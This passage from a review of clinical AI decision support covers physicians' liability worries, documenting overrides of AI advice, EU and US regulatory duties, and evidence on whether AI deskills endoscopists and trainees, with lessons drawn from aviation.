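Interviews suggest that uncertainty about what their clicks put on record also discourages physicians from reporting an AI tool's errors. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 US physicians a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians compared it to the safety warnings in their existing software, where a click records that the prescriber has reviewed a drug's risks. They didn't know whether opening the AI's explanation, or ticking a box to say that its advice was wrong, would count in the same way. One said they would give the tool no feedback except text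 already in the medical notes. Another would email the medical director about an error instead of using the tool's feedback button, for fear of becoming responsible for catching its mistakes.

*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) reports on ten physicians who appear to be among the same 19. Most said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. The mock-juror experiments suggest that this instinct is partly mistaken. Ignoring the AI offered no clear protection when its advice was unusual, and doing so increased blame when the advice was standard or the AI had found a real abnormality. Mansi and Riedl also warn that physicians often misjudge their legal risk and change how they practise anyway.

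A course could correct some of this by telling staff what the software records, who can see it, and whether feedback to the manufacturer or the quality team becomes part of the patient's record. The answers depend on the hospital and the country, so a general course on AI can't supply them.

### What to write when overriding the advice

In difficult cases, the physicians in these interviews already consult a specialist or pharmacist, check the guidelines and write down both, a habit that also suits disagreements with AI. One had testified in a malpractice case where a doctor was held liable for harm that resulted after he or she consulted a colleague but departed from the guidelines. A colleague's agreement therefore helps most when the note also explains the medical reasons.

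A useful note lets another clinician understand the decision without knowing how it turned out. It records what the system advised and when, what the clinician knew that the system did not, what she decided and why, whom she consulted, and what would make her change the plan. For the woman with chest pain in Heslin's teaching case, whom the AI tool wanted to admit, it might read:

> 14:10. The AI tool rates her risk as intermediate and advises admission for repeat troponins. It appears to have used only "chest pain". Her pain is sharp and changes with position, and pressing on her chest reproduces it. Her heart tracing is normal. Dr Shah has examined her and agrees that she does not need admission if her troponins are normal. She will have two troponin tests before discharge, and we will admit her if either is raised. She knows the tool advised admission and prefers to go home. She should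 return at once if the pain worsens or she becomes breathless.

A note that reads only "AI advice overridden, clinical judgement" is quicker to write but gives the next doctor almost no information. A full note also helps the patient, because the colleague who takes over at 3 p.m. knows which result to wait for. Clinicians should write the note before the outcome is known. They should record a surprising recommendation they accepted in the same way, since they may have to justify that decision too.

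Prescribers can't write this much every time they override a drug alert. A department could reserve full notes for decisions where a mistake would cause serious harm, and use a short list of specific reasons for the rest. None of the mock-juror experiments varied the quality of the note, so its effect on blame is unknown.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them under their own authority. A hospital is normally a deployer. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, weakening one training duty and postponing others.

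| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Already applies; new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Assigning trained people to oversight (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

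The original Article 4 required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", taking into account people's existing knowledge, the setting and the patients concerned, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means", so a hospital must make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a particular result. The regulation's preamble explains that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

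A hospital could probably meet this duty with a well-chosen course, without testing whether its doctors can recognise wrong advice. The European Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, which may clarify the expected standard.

The duties for high-risk systems are closer to the skills that clinicians need. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, "disregard, override or reverse the output", and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority and support matter as much as training. For example, a nurse who has completed every course still lacks the authority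 to oversee a sepsis alert if the nurse can't call a doctor unless the score is high.

The later date, August 2028, applies to AI in products that already need outside safety assessment under other EU laws, including many medical devices. The earlier date applies to a separate list of sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients. A hospital may also wait longer for the full protection on older software, because manufacturers can keep supplying a model first sold before the deadline without new obligations unless its design changes significantly.

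The Omnibus could also narrow the oversight rules for medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit the matching requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Those articles include the provider's duty to design for oversight. The hospital's duty to assign trained people is in Article 26, so it would remain.

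### Duties and advice elsewhere

The main US rule on decision support is about the software. Federal law exempts some programs from regulation as medical devices if, among other conditions, a health professional can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations and is not meant to "rely primarily" on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on how it interprets these conditions. The guidance is not legally binding. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses and how they tested it. The FDA also said it would not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if it meets the other conditions.

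The condition gives clinicians a chance to check a recommendation, but doesn't require anyone to teach them how. The experiments on explanations showed that clinicians who can see the basis for wrong advice often follow it anyway. Hospitals could still use the developer's description as teaching material, since it should cover the inputs and limits that staff need to know.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, issued joint guidance in September 2025. It recommends training that fits each person's role and covers the limits of the tools they use, along with monitoring of the tools and confidential reporting of safety problems. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital that ignored it would not fail accreditation for that reason alone. Confidential reporting might reassure physicians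 who, like those in the interviews, avoid feedback buttons for legal reasons.

Ahpra, Australia's national regulator of health professionals, addresses its guidance on AI to individual clinicians. The guidance explains how the existing codes of conduct, which bind every registered practitioner, apply to AI tools. Practitioners remain responsible for safe care and must apply their own judgement to anything the AI produces. Ahpra advises them at least to read the product information on how developers trained and tested the tool, what it is for and where they shouldn't use it. If their hospital provides no training, they are still responsible for knowing enough to use the tool safely.

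## Do clinicians lose skills, or fail to build them, when they work with AI?

Regulators expect clinicians to catch an AI system's mistakes, which is hard if they can't do the task themselves. Routine use of AI might weaken experienced clinicians' ability to work without it (deskilling) or stop trainees from developing that ability (never-skilling). Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where patients are less likely to develop bowel cancer later if their endoscopist has a higher adenoma detection rate.

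### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection program in late 2021. From then on, the program switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the program arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

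The endoscopists' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the later patients were like the earlier ones, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of them at their earlier detection rate.

The before-and-after comparison in this study is observational, so anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall. Some reviews wrongly call the study a randomised trial. Its centres did belong to one, which assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without AI according to the date, but nobody randomly assigned endoscopists to start using AI or to carry on without it.

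In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. He suggests that busier, more tired endoscopists may have found less. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could have affected the result. They explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations. Since the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies, some of which replaced screening ones, the endoscopists' total workload probably rose less than the count did.

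People from a waiting list may also differ from earlier patients. The second group was younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which would lower the detection rate, but included more men (45.4%, compared with 38.0%), which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower once the centres had AI. But they could adjust only for recorded information, and the reason for the examination was missing in 37% of cases.

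In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) writes that hidden differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the researchers say little about how they selected patients. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the first period, and such similar counts would be odd if the researchers had simply taken every eligible patient.

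The study also did not record withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back. Zhou considers this important because endoscopists find fewer adenomas when their inspections are shorter. Budzyń and colleagues list the missing data as a limitation. Even if withdrawals had become faster, the cause could have been a crowded schedule or a habit of relying on AI.

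The secondary results were less clear than the main one. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about a fifth was proportionally the same as the drop in the detection rate, but it was not statistically significant. Advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not decline (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). The endoscopists may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas were so rare that a large change could have gone undetected.

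The fall was also uneven. At the centre with the highest starting rate, detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%. Excluding that centre, the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that chance could explain. The five female endoscopists started at 37.5% and the 14 men at 25.2%, and both groups ended at 22.4%. The best performers may have declined more because they had more skill to lose. But people who score unusually well in one period also tend to score closer to average in the next, whatever happens in between, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed.

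If the effect is real, it makes the trials that established the benefit of AI harder to interpret. The Polish endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had AI. After it arrived, they found them in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it, both lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials exaggerate the benefit because the endoscopists in them also use AI, and so do worse than usual when it is off. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

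### Lost skill or reduced attention?

Osmani doubts that people with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. An endoscopist who expects a coloured box to appear may search less actively, and may keep doing so when she works without the AI. Either change leaves her patients worse off, but she could correct a habit much faster than she could relearn a skill.

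An eye-tracking experiment gives this explanation some support. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 21 people, about half of them novices, watched 29 short colonoscopy videos once with AI and once without it, three weeks apart. With AI, their eyes travelled about 7% less across the screen, and about 11% less in videos that contained no polyp (a growth on the bowel lining, which may or may not be an adenoma). Troya and colleagues think the viewers kept their gaze more focused while they waited for the AI to show a box.

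The AI detected polyps in a median of 1.2 seconds, but viewers took about three seconds with or without its help. They found the same number of polyps either way, typically 16 of 17, so the narrower search did not appear to reduce detection in this test. With AI, they mistook normal lining for a polyp more often, in a median of six videos instead of four.

Less eye movement does not necessarily mean a worse search. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* links slow, steady eye movement to finding more adenomas, perhaps because a viewer must rest her gaze on a small growth for at least a tenth of a second to recognise it. Where she looks may matter more. In a trial described in AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, an eye tracker guided 18 endoscopists to look at the outer parts of the screen. They found adenomas in 53.3% of colonoscopies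 with this guidance and 39.2% without it.

These studies make it plausible that AI could lower detection by changing how endoscopists visually search. None shows that the change persists once the AI is off, which it would have to do to explain the Polish result. The viewers in Troya's study knew each time whether they would have AI, and nobody tested them after months of using it.

In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does one part of a job, people practise that part less and attend more to others. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining, including its blind spots. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is off or wrong.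 Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how well the endoscopists exposed the lining, so their study can't show whether this shift happened. Patients examined without AI would have gained little from it, because the endoscopists found adenomas in fewer of them than before AI was introduced.

### Studies that found no loss

In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling in only the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for deskilling and did not find it.

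| Study | Use of AI when researchers measured unaided detection | Change in unaided detection |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | On other days, for about three months | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | None; AI had been removed | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced endoscopists | None; AI had been removed | 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost no change after allowing for who did each colonoscopy |
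| Japan, 53 endoscopists | In half the examination rooms, for three years | No decline |

The Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), is the most informative about lasting effects. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure is quicker to record than the adenoma detection rate because it needs no laboratory result, but it depends on the endoscopist's estimate of the polyp's size.

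Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The bottom of that interval would mean a drop from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial is therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but it can't rule out a smaller loss.

Both results may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori, a senior researcher on the Polish study, also co-authored the trial.

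The Japanese study is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because its endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital that had installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, matched so that the patients were similar. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

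For each group, the researchers plotted a running total that rose when an endoscopist found an adenoma and fell when she did not, so a lasting decline in skill would have bent the line downwards. In colonoscopies without AI, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving, while the others showed no significant change.

People can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill caused by AI. The matching was also imperfect. The patients examined without AI had 31 invasive cancers, while those examined with it had 16. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) attributes this gap to unmeasured differences. The researchers suggest that the stronger endoscopists may have learned something from using AI that carried over to their unaided work, but also say that existing studies of deskilling are too varied for firm conclusions.

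In their reply to van de Sande and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori fairly describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. The Polish result is good reason to measure how clinicians perform without AI, but the later studies make a large, lasting loss of skill look less likely, at least in colonoscopy. Those studies provide little evidence about tasks such as diagnosis with a language model, in which the AI can take over the reasoning as well as the search.

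### Why trainees may be at greater risk

An experienced clinician who relies on AI can fall back on skills learned earlier, but a trainee may never have built them. Ke and colleagues make this argument in *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Trainees learn to diagnose by struggling through cases, getting some wrong and finding out why. If an AI supplies the diagnosis, the trainee "logs the hours but bypasses the mental work those hours are meant to ...", according to the paper as quoted by OnlineMedEd, a medical education company.

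Ke and colleagues call the result "false proficiency", meaning competence that lasts only while the AI is available. Suppose two residents each diagnose 90% of cases correctly with AI, but without it one gets 80% right and the other 55%. A supervisor who sees only their AI-assisted work can't tell them apart, and the second resident may not know she has a problem. She could qualify, move to a hospital without the software and discover the gap while treating patients.

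According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, a finding from educational psychology. Guidance that helps a beginner can become redundant or even disruptive once she has built a mental framework for the problem. The right amount of help therefore depends on the stage of training.

This effect implies, if anything, that beginners benefit most from guidance. It doesn't show on its own that AI harms them. The never-skilling argument also requires that a finished answer replace the beginner's thinking instead of guiding it. That is plausible for a resident who copies the AI's diagnosis into the notes, but less so for one who asks the AI why her own diagnosis was wrong.

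*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that a clinician's expertise varies by topic. A cardiologist with 20 years' experience may have no mental picture of a rare tropical infection, which puts her in much the same position as a student. If she relies on AI for every such case, she may never learn to recognise one, even though she keeps her cardiology skills.

Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* describes never-skilling as a model of a risk and an agenda for research, not a proven phenomenon. When the paper appeared, there was no direct causal evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. To prove it, researchers would have to show that trainees who learned with AI do worse without AI than similar trainees who learned in the usual way.

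### Evidence that AI can teach

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) made roughly that comparison and found the opposite. It followed six new endoscopists in Kraków, three trained with AI and three without. Each did at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training. The study then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed without AI after qualifying.

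| First 1,000 unaided colonoscopies per endoscopist | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Detection of sessile lesions (flat growths that are easy to miss) | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Median withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI's frequent alerts, many of them false, got trainees into the habit of stopping to inspect the lining. The longer withdrawal times fit that explanation, but 38% of those times were missing. The result for sessile lesions is also evidence against a concern in Levartovsky and Kopylov's letter on the Polish study, that trainees will learn to look for the AI's marks instead of polyps and so miss the flat growths that AI is worse at finding.

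The study's result is less certain than its 6,000 patients suggest, because it compares only three endoscopists with three others. They were not assigned at random, their mentors may have differed, and the researchers had no record of how well each had done during training. The observed gap in detection rates was about five points, but endoscopists vary a good deal. If their true rates typically differ from the average by about five points, two groups of three will often be at least four points apart by luck alone.

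The inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial provide a better test, because the researchers compared each one with their own earlier performance. AI raised their polyp detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. After they stopped using it, the rate was 36.3%, but by then the endoscopists who had always found more polyps were doing a larger share of the colonoscopies. When the researchers adjusted for who did each colonoscopy, they found almost no gain over the original rate (odds ratio 1.03). They did not adjust this figure for differences between patients, who were older in the final phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease, in which endoscopists found fewer polyps. Both differences would tend to raise detection, so they could hide a small loss of skill.

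The AI helped these seven people while they used it, but it did not measurably improve or harm their performance without it. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction. They had also gained about 17 months' experience since the first phase. If they would normally have improved in that time, an unchanged rate could hide some never-skilling.

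In an Italian study, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight radiology residents score lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. They worked without AI, with AI on request, and with the AI's score always visible. When AI was optional, the residents requested it in about 70% of cases. With AI, they made smaller errors and agreed with each other more, and they generally resisted its large mistakes. The researchers describe this as upskilling. But they measured the improvement while the residents were using AI, and false proficiency would produce the same result. To show that the residents had learned, the researchers would have had to test them again without AI.

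The field study of AI Consult at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Kenya comes closer to measuring learning, because clinicians' first attempts, made before any warning appeared, improved. If the tool had only corrected errors, those first attempts would not have improved.

This study is the most encouraging evidence that AI can teach clinicians during ordinary care. But the clinicians knew that the software would check their work, and the researchers did not switch the warnings off to see whether the better habits lasted, so it is not yet evidence of lasting skill.

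### Answers and feedback

AI Consult differs from a program that names the diagnosis mainly in what the clinician does before the AI responds. Monnerat, summarizing Ke and colleagues, distinguishes "answer-delivery" AI, which may let a learner skip the mental effort, from "learning-mode" AI, which asks questions and gives feedback.

In the earlier example, a woman of 58 has had three weeks of fever and weight loss and has a new heart murmur. A student types in these findings, and an answer-delivery tool gives the probable diagnosis as endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining or valves. The student now knows what to write down but has not practised connecting the fever with the murmur, and may not connect them next time.

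A learning-mode tool would first ask what she thinks is wrong. Suppose she suggests pneumonia. The tool asks which findings pneumonia doesn't explain, and she notices the murmur. It asks what could cause both a murmur and a fever, and she thinks of an infected valve. It confirms the diagnosis only after she has named it, then shows what she overlooked and asks which test she would order. She has recalled what she knows, made a mistake, and learned which finding should have changed her mind.

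The same language model can work either way, depending on its instructions and on when the student consults it. A tool can also fall between the two. For example, an endoscopist who uses AI still practises classifying the growths it marks but gets less practice at finding them. The program also gives her no feedback, so she learns whether she was right only if she removes the growth and reads the laboratory report.

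A student has little defence against AI feedback that is confident but wrong. If the AI rejects her correct diagnosis and explains why, she may learn the error as a rule and apply it to later patients, which is called mis-skilling. A tool that only delivers answers can also cause mis-skilling, so teachers should check either type of tool for accuracy on the cases that students will practise. The distinction between answers and feedback fits what educators know about practice, but no trial described here compared the two types of tool and then tested clinical trainees without AI.

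### How a trial could detect lasting loss

A convincing trial would randomly assign the clinicians instead of the patients. Every endoscopist would first work without AI for several months to establish a starting rate. Half would then use AI for a year or more while the other half continued without it, and both groups would do some colonoscopies with the AI off throughout. If the government suspended a screening programme halfway through, the suspension would affect both groups alike. Finally, the researchers would withdraw the AI completely and keep measuring for another six months.

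They would also record withdrawal times and eye movements, and give everyone a supervised test on the same set of videos. Endoscopists trying their best on a test should do well if they have merely become less attentive at work, but not if they have lost the skill. The combination of results would show what had happened:

| Unaided detection at work, compared with the group that never used AI | Supervised video test | Likely explanation |
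|---|---|---|
| Lower while using AI, normal soon after it is withdrawn | Normal throughout | Reduced attention |
| Lower while using AI, recovers over months | Lower, then recovers | Skill loss that reverses with practice |
| Lower while using AI, still lower six months later | Still lower | Lasting skill loss |
| No difference | No difference | No loss large enough to detect |

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. These trials need fewer people than trials with separate groups, but they work well only if the effect of the first period wears off before the second begins. If skill loss lasts, an endoscopist who started with AI would carry the loss into her period without it, a problem that separate groups avoid.

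To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, the trial would need about 810 colonoscopies in each group if all endoscopists were equally skilled. If their rates typically vary by five percentage points and each performs 100 colonoscopies, it would need nearly 1,900 per group, or about 19 endoscopists in each. The Polish study had 19 endoscopists in total and no comparison group.

A trial of never-skilling would need a different design, because beginners have no earlier skill to compare with their later performance. Researchers would randomly assign new trainees to learn with a tool that gives answers, a tool that gives feedback, or neither. They would then test all the trainees with and without AI at the end of training and again a year later. If the trainees given answers had false proficiency, they would score about as well as the others with AI but worse without it. Trainees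 who had merely learned more slowly would catch up by the time they were tested again.

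## How can clinicians keep the ability to work unaided?

A trial that could show whether AI erodes clinicians' skills would take years, and departments that already use AI have to decide in the meantime which skills to protect. They can't protect all of them, because practising tasks without AI takes staff time away from patients and from learning something new.

### Which skills are worth keeping

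Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and senior executive at the MetroHealth System, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery couldn't fix an operation that went wrong without knowing how to open the abdomen. Now, 15 or 20 years later, he says they don't need that skill, because the technology has improved and surgeons can handle many of these complications without open surgery (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

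Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, also thinks some skills can lapse. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), he says he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind. In the AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, he adds that students no longer need to memorise the Krebs cycle (the reactions by which cells release energy) or how ten different seizure drugs work. Schools had a similar argument about calculators in the 1960s. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), fears for pupils' basic mathematics proved unfounded because schools preserved the core skills and put more emphasis on higher-order reasoning. The paper cautions that the comparison may not hold for AI, which is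 moving into judgement and interpretation.

Chehade's story is also limited because it is one surgeon's recollection and refers to "many" complications, not all. The comparison with AI is imperfect too, since a surgeon using a robot still performs the operation, while a doctor may accept an AI's diagnosis without making their own.

Wachter himself limits which skills can lapse, arguing that professionals need to be decent at a skill without AI to work well with it. This is most convincing when they have to notice what the AI left out, such as a growth that a detection program missed. Other checks need much less skill: a nurse who knows the usual dose of a drug can catch a tenfold error in a computed dose, even if she couldn't do the full calculation.

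A department could choose which skills to protect by asking how often the AI is unavailable, how fast a human would have to step in, and how bad a miss would be. Availability depends on where people work. Verdonk's *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters* (2026) lists remote practices, military operations and disaster relief as settings where AI may be unavailable. Wachter and Jesse Burk-Rafel argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026 that doctors must know from memory what they need for urgent decisions, but can look up much of the rest. A Greek news report, topontiki.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη και Ιατρική Εκπαίδευση* (2026), summarises their article.

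Here is how the test might apply to four skills:

| Skill | How often is the tool absent? | How fast must a human act? | How bad is a miss? | Who should keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising sepsis at the bedside | In every outage, and whenever the signs are not in the chart | Within minutes to an hour | Possibly fatal | All ward staff |
| Finding adenomas | In rooms without the program, and whenever it misses one | During the examination | Possibly a later cancer | All endoscopists |
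| Opening an abdomen in an emergency | When keyhole surgery can't control a complication | Within minutes | Possibly fatal | Enough surgeons to cover every shift |
| Recalling how a rarely used seizure drug works | Rarely | Usually after time to look it up | Usually minor | Specialists |

The third row shows that a hospital can keep a skill without every clinician keeping it, as long as someone who has it can arrive in time. The first row shows why Burk-Rafel and Wachter give physical examination a central place in training. A sepsis score that uses only the chart is effectively unavailable for a patient whose main sign is blotchy skin, even when the software is working.

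### What pilots forget

How often people need to practise a skill depends on how quickly it fades, which researchers have studied more thoroughly in pilots than in doctors. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped all their flying for four months, and tested them again. Hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up well, but the pilots got significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as recalling the steps of a procedure, calculating in their heads, and recognising that something was abnormal.

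Automation now does much of an airline pilot's work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows the pilot what control movements to make) off. Even so, their scanning and control skills were mostly intact, though somewhat rusty.

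The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, and none of them had been practising it. Nearly all could still operate the older radio equipment, but the pilots no longer checked the chart, worked out where they were or thought about what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

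The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that announce instrument failures, then made one altimeter give false readings. All the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but five never looked at the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who sometimes practised such failures in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. A hospital that rehearses the same AI error every year could have the same problem.

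Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. This may be because pilots who keep following the automation's work in their heads also keep their skills. But the experiment didn't compare the 16 pilots with pilots who had flown without automation, or with their own earlier scores, so it can't show that automation caused the errors.

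If medicine follows the same pattern, an endoscopist's ability to steer the camera should last longer than a physician's ability to work through a list of possible diagnoses, which is the kind of reasoning language models take over. Evidence from medicine suggests that manual skills can last. In a 2011 study by Boet and colleagues, anaesthetists still performed well a year after a single simulation session on cutting an emergency airway through the front of the neck.

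Practice also works better when people spread it out. In a 2006 trial by Moulton and colleagues, 38 junior surgical residents learned to join tiny blood vessels. Half had four training sessions in one day, and the other half had them a week apart. A month later, the residents with weekly sessions did better on most measures. The best gap between sessions depends on how long people need to remember. When Cepeda and colleagues (2008) taught obscure facts to more than 1,350 people, those tested after a year remembered most if they had reviewed the facts about three to five weeks after first learning them. This study tested memory for facts rather than clinical skills, but a department with 12 hours a year for unaided practice should probably schedule an hour a month instead of using all 12 hours in one block.

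### Rules for pilots, and where the comparison fails

Aviation regulators have built some of this research into their rules. In the United States, pilots may still fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but after six months without practice they may no longer fly by instruments, which demands more thinking. Airline pilots face stricter requirements. Wachter notes that they must pass simulator tests every six months, and *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union requires 48 hours in a simulator every three years.

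Manual flying on ordinary flights is mostly a matter of guidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert about it in 2013 and updated the alert in 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. The FAA's current advice, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends practices for airlines. AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* reported that a published draft encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand on regular flights. The worry was that pilots who rely too heavily on automation may not be ready to take control suddenly. Ong and colleagues, who include staff from Lufthansa's flight safety department, add that pilots fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good.

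Hospitals can't simply copy these arrangements. Passengers lose little when a pilot flies by hand on a clear day with a copilot watching, but a patient may miss an earlier diagnosis when a clinician works without AI. Pilots also soon learn when they are off course, whereas an endoscopist may never learn that she missed an adenoma. Ong and colleagues point out that realistic simulation is harder in medicine because patients aren't standardised as aircraft are, and that aviation has better-funded central oversight. An automatic landing system also has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use it, but no language model has such clearly defined limits.

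The pilots in Casner's study also had the advantage of having all learned to fly by hand before they came to depend on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring findings on hand-eye skills may not apply to future pilots who get less of that early training. Medical trainees who have had AI from the start may already be in this position.

### Learning a task before using AI for it

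Several medical schools therefore have students learn some tasks unaided first. UBC Faculty of Medicine's *Generative AI in Clinical Reasoning & Documentation* sets out some of the most specific rules. Medical students at the University of British Columbia may not use AI to generate a list of possible diagnoses, a choice of tests or a treatment plan independently, or to write or edit clinical notes. In the first three years, they can't independently use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and in the fourth they need explicit approval and the patient's consent. They may use AI for general study, but not with real patients' cases.

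Wachter thinks students should learn to write notes before they use software that writes notes for them, although such software is not decision support. While typing his own notes, he sometimes realised that he had forgotten to ask the patient something. A student who receives a finished note may lose that prompt to think.

Teachers elsewhere use lighter rules. At George Washington University, Rohini Ganjoo sometimes has students solve problems in class with their laptops closed. Youngjin Cho at the University of Georgia tells students in written guidance to think for themselves before checking with AI. At the University of Missouri, where a committee has reworked the curriculum, students might have to find which parts of an AI's answer are accurate and which are invented. This exercise tests their ability to supervise AI more than their ability to work without it. *The AI blind spot reckoning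 in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) describes a different safeguard at Banner Health, a US hospital system that scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it.

A rule based on year of study is easy to enforce but ignores differences between students and between tasks. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) propose deciding task by task for each learner. Their framework distinguishes tasks that AI can do for the learner, those where it extends an expert's abilities, those where it supports a learner who keeps control of the reasoning, and those where only a human should teach. A resident might therefore use AI freely for a familiar heart condition but have to work through a rare infection with a supervisor.

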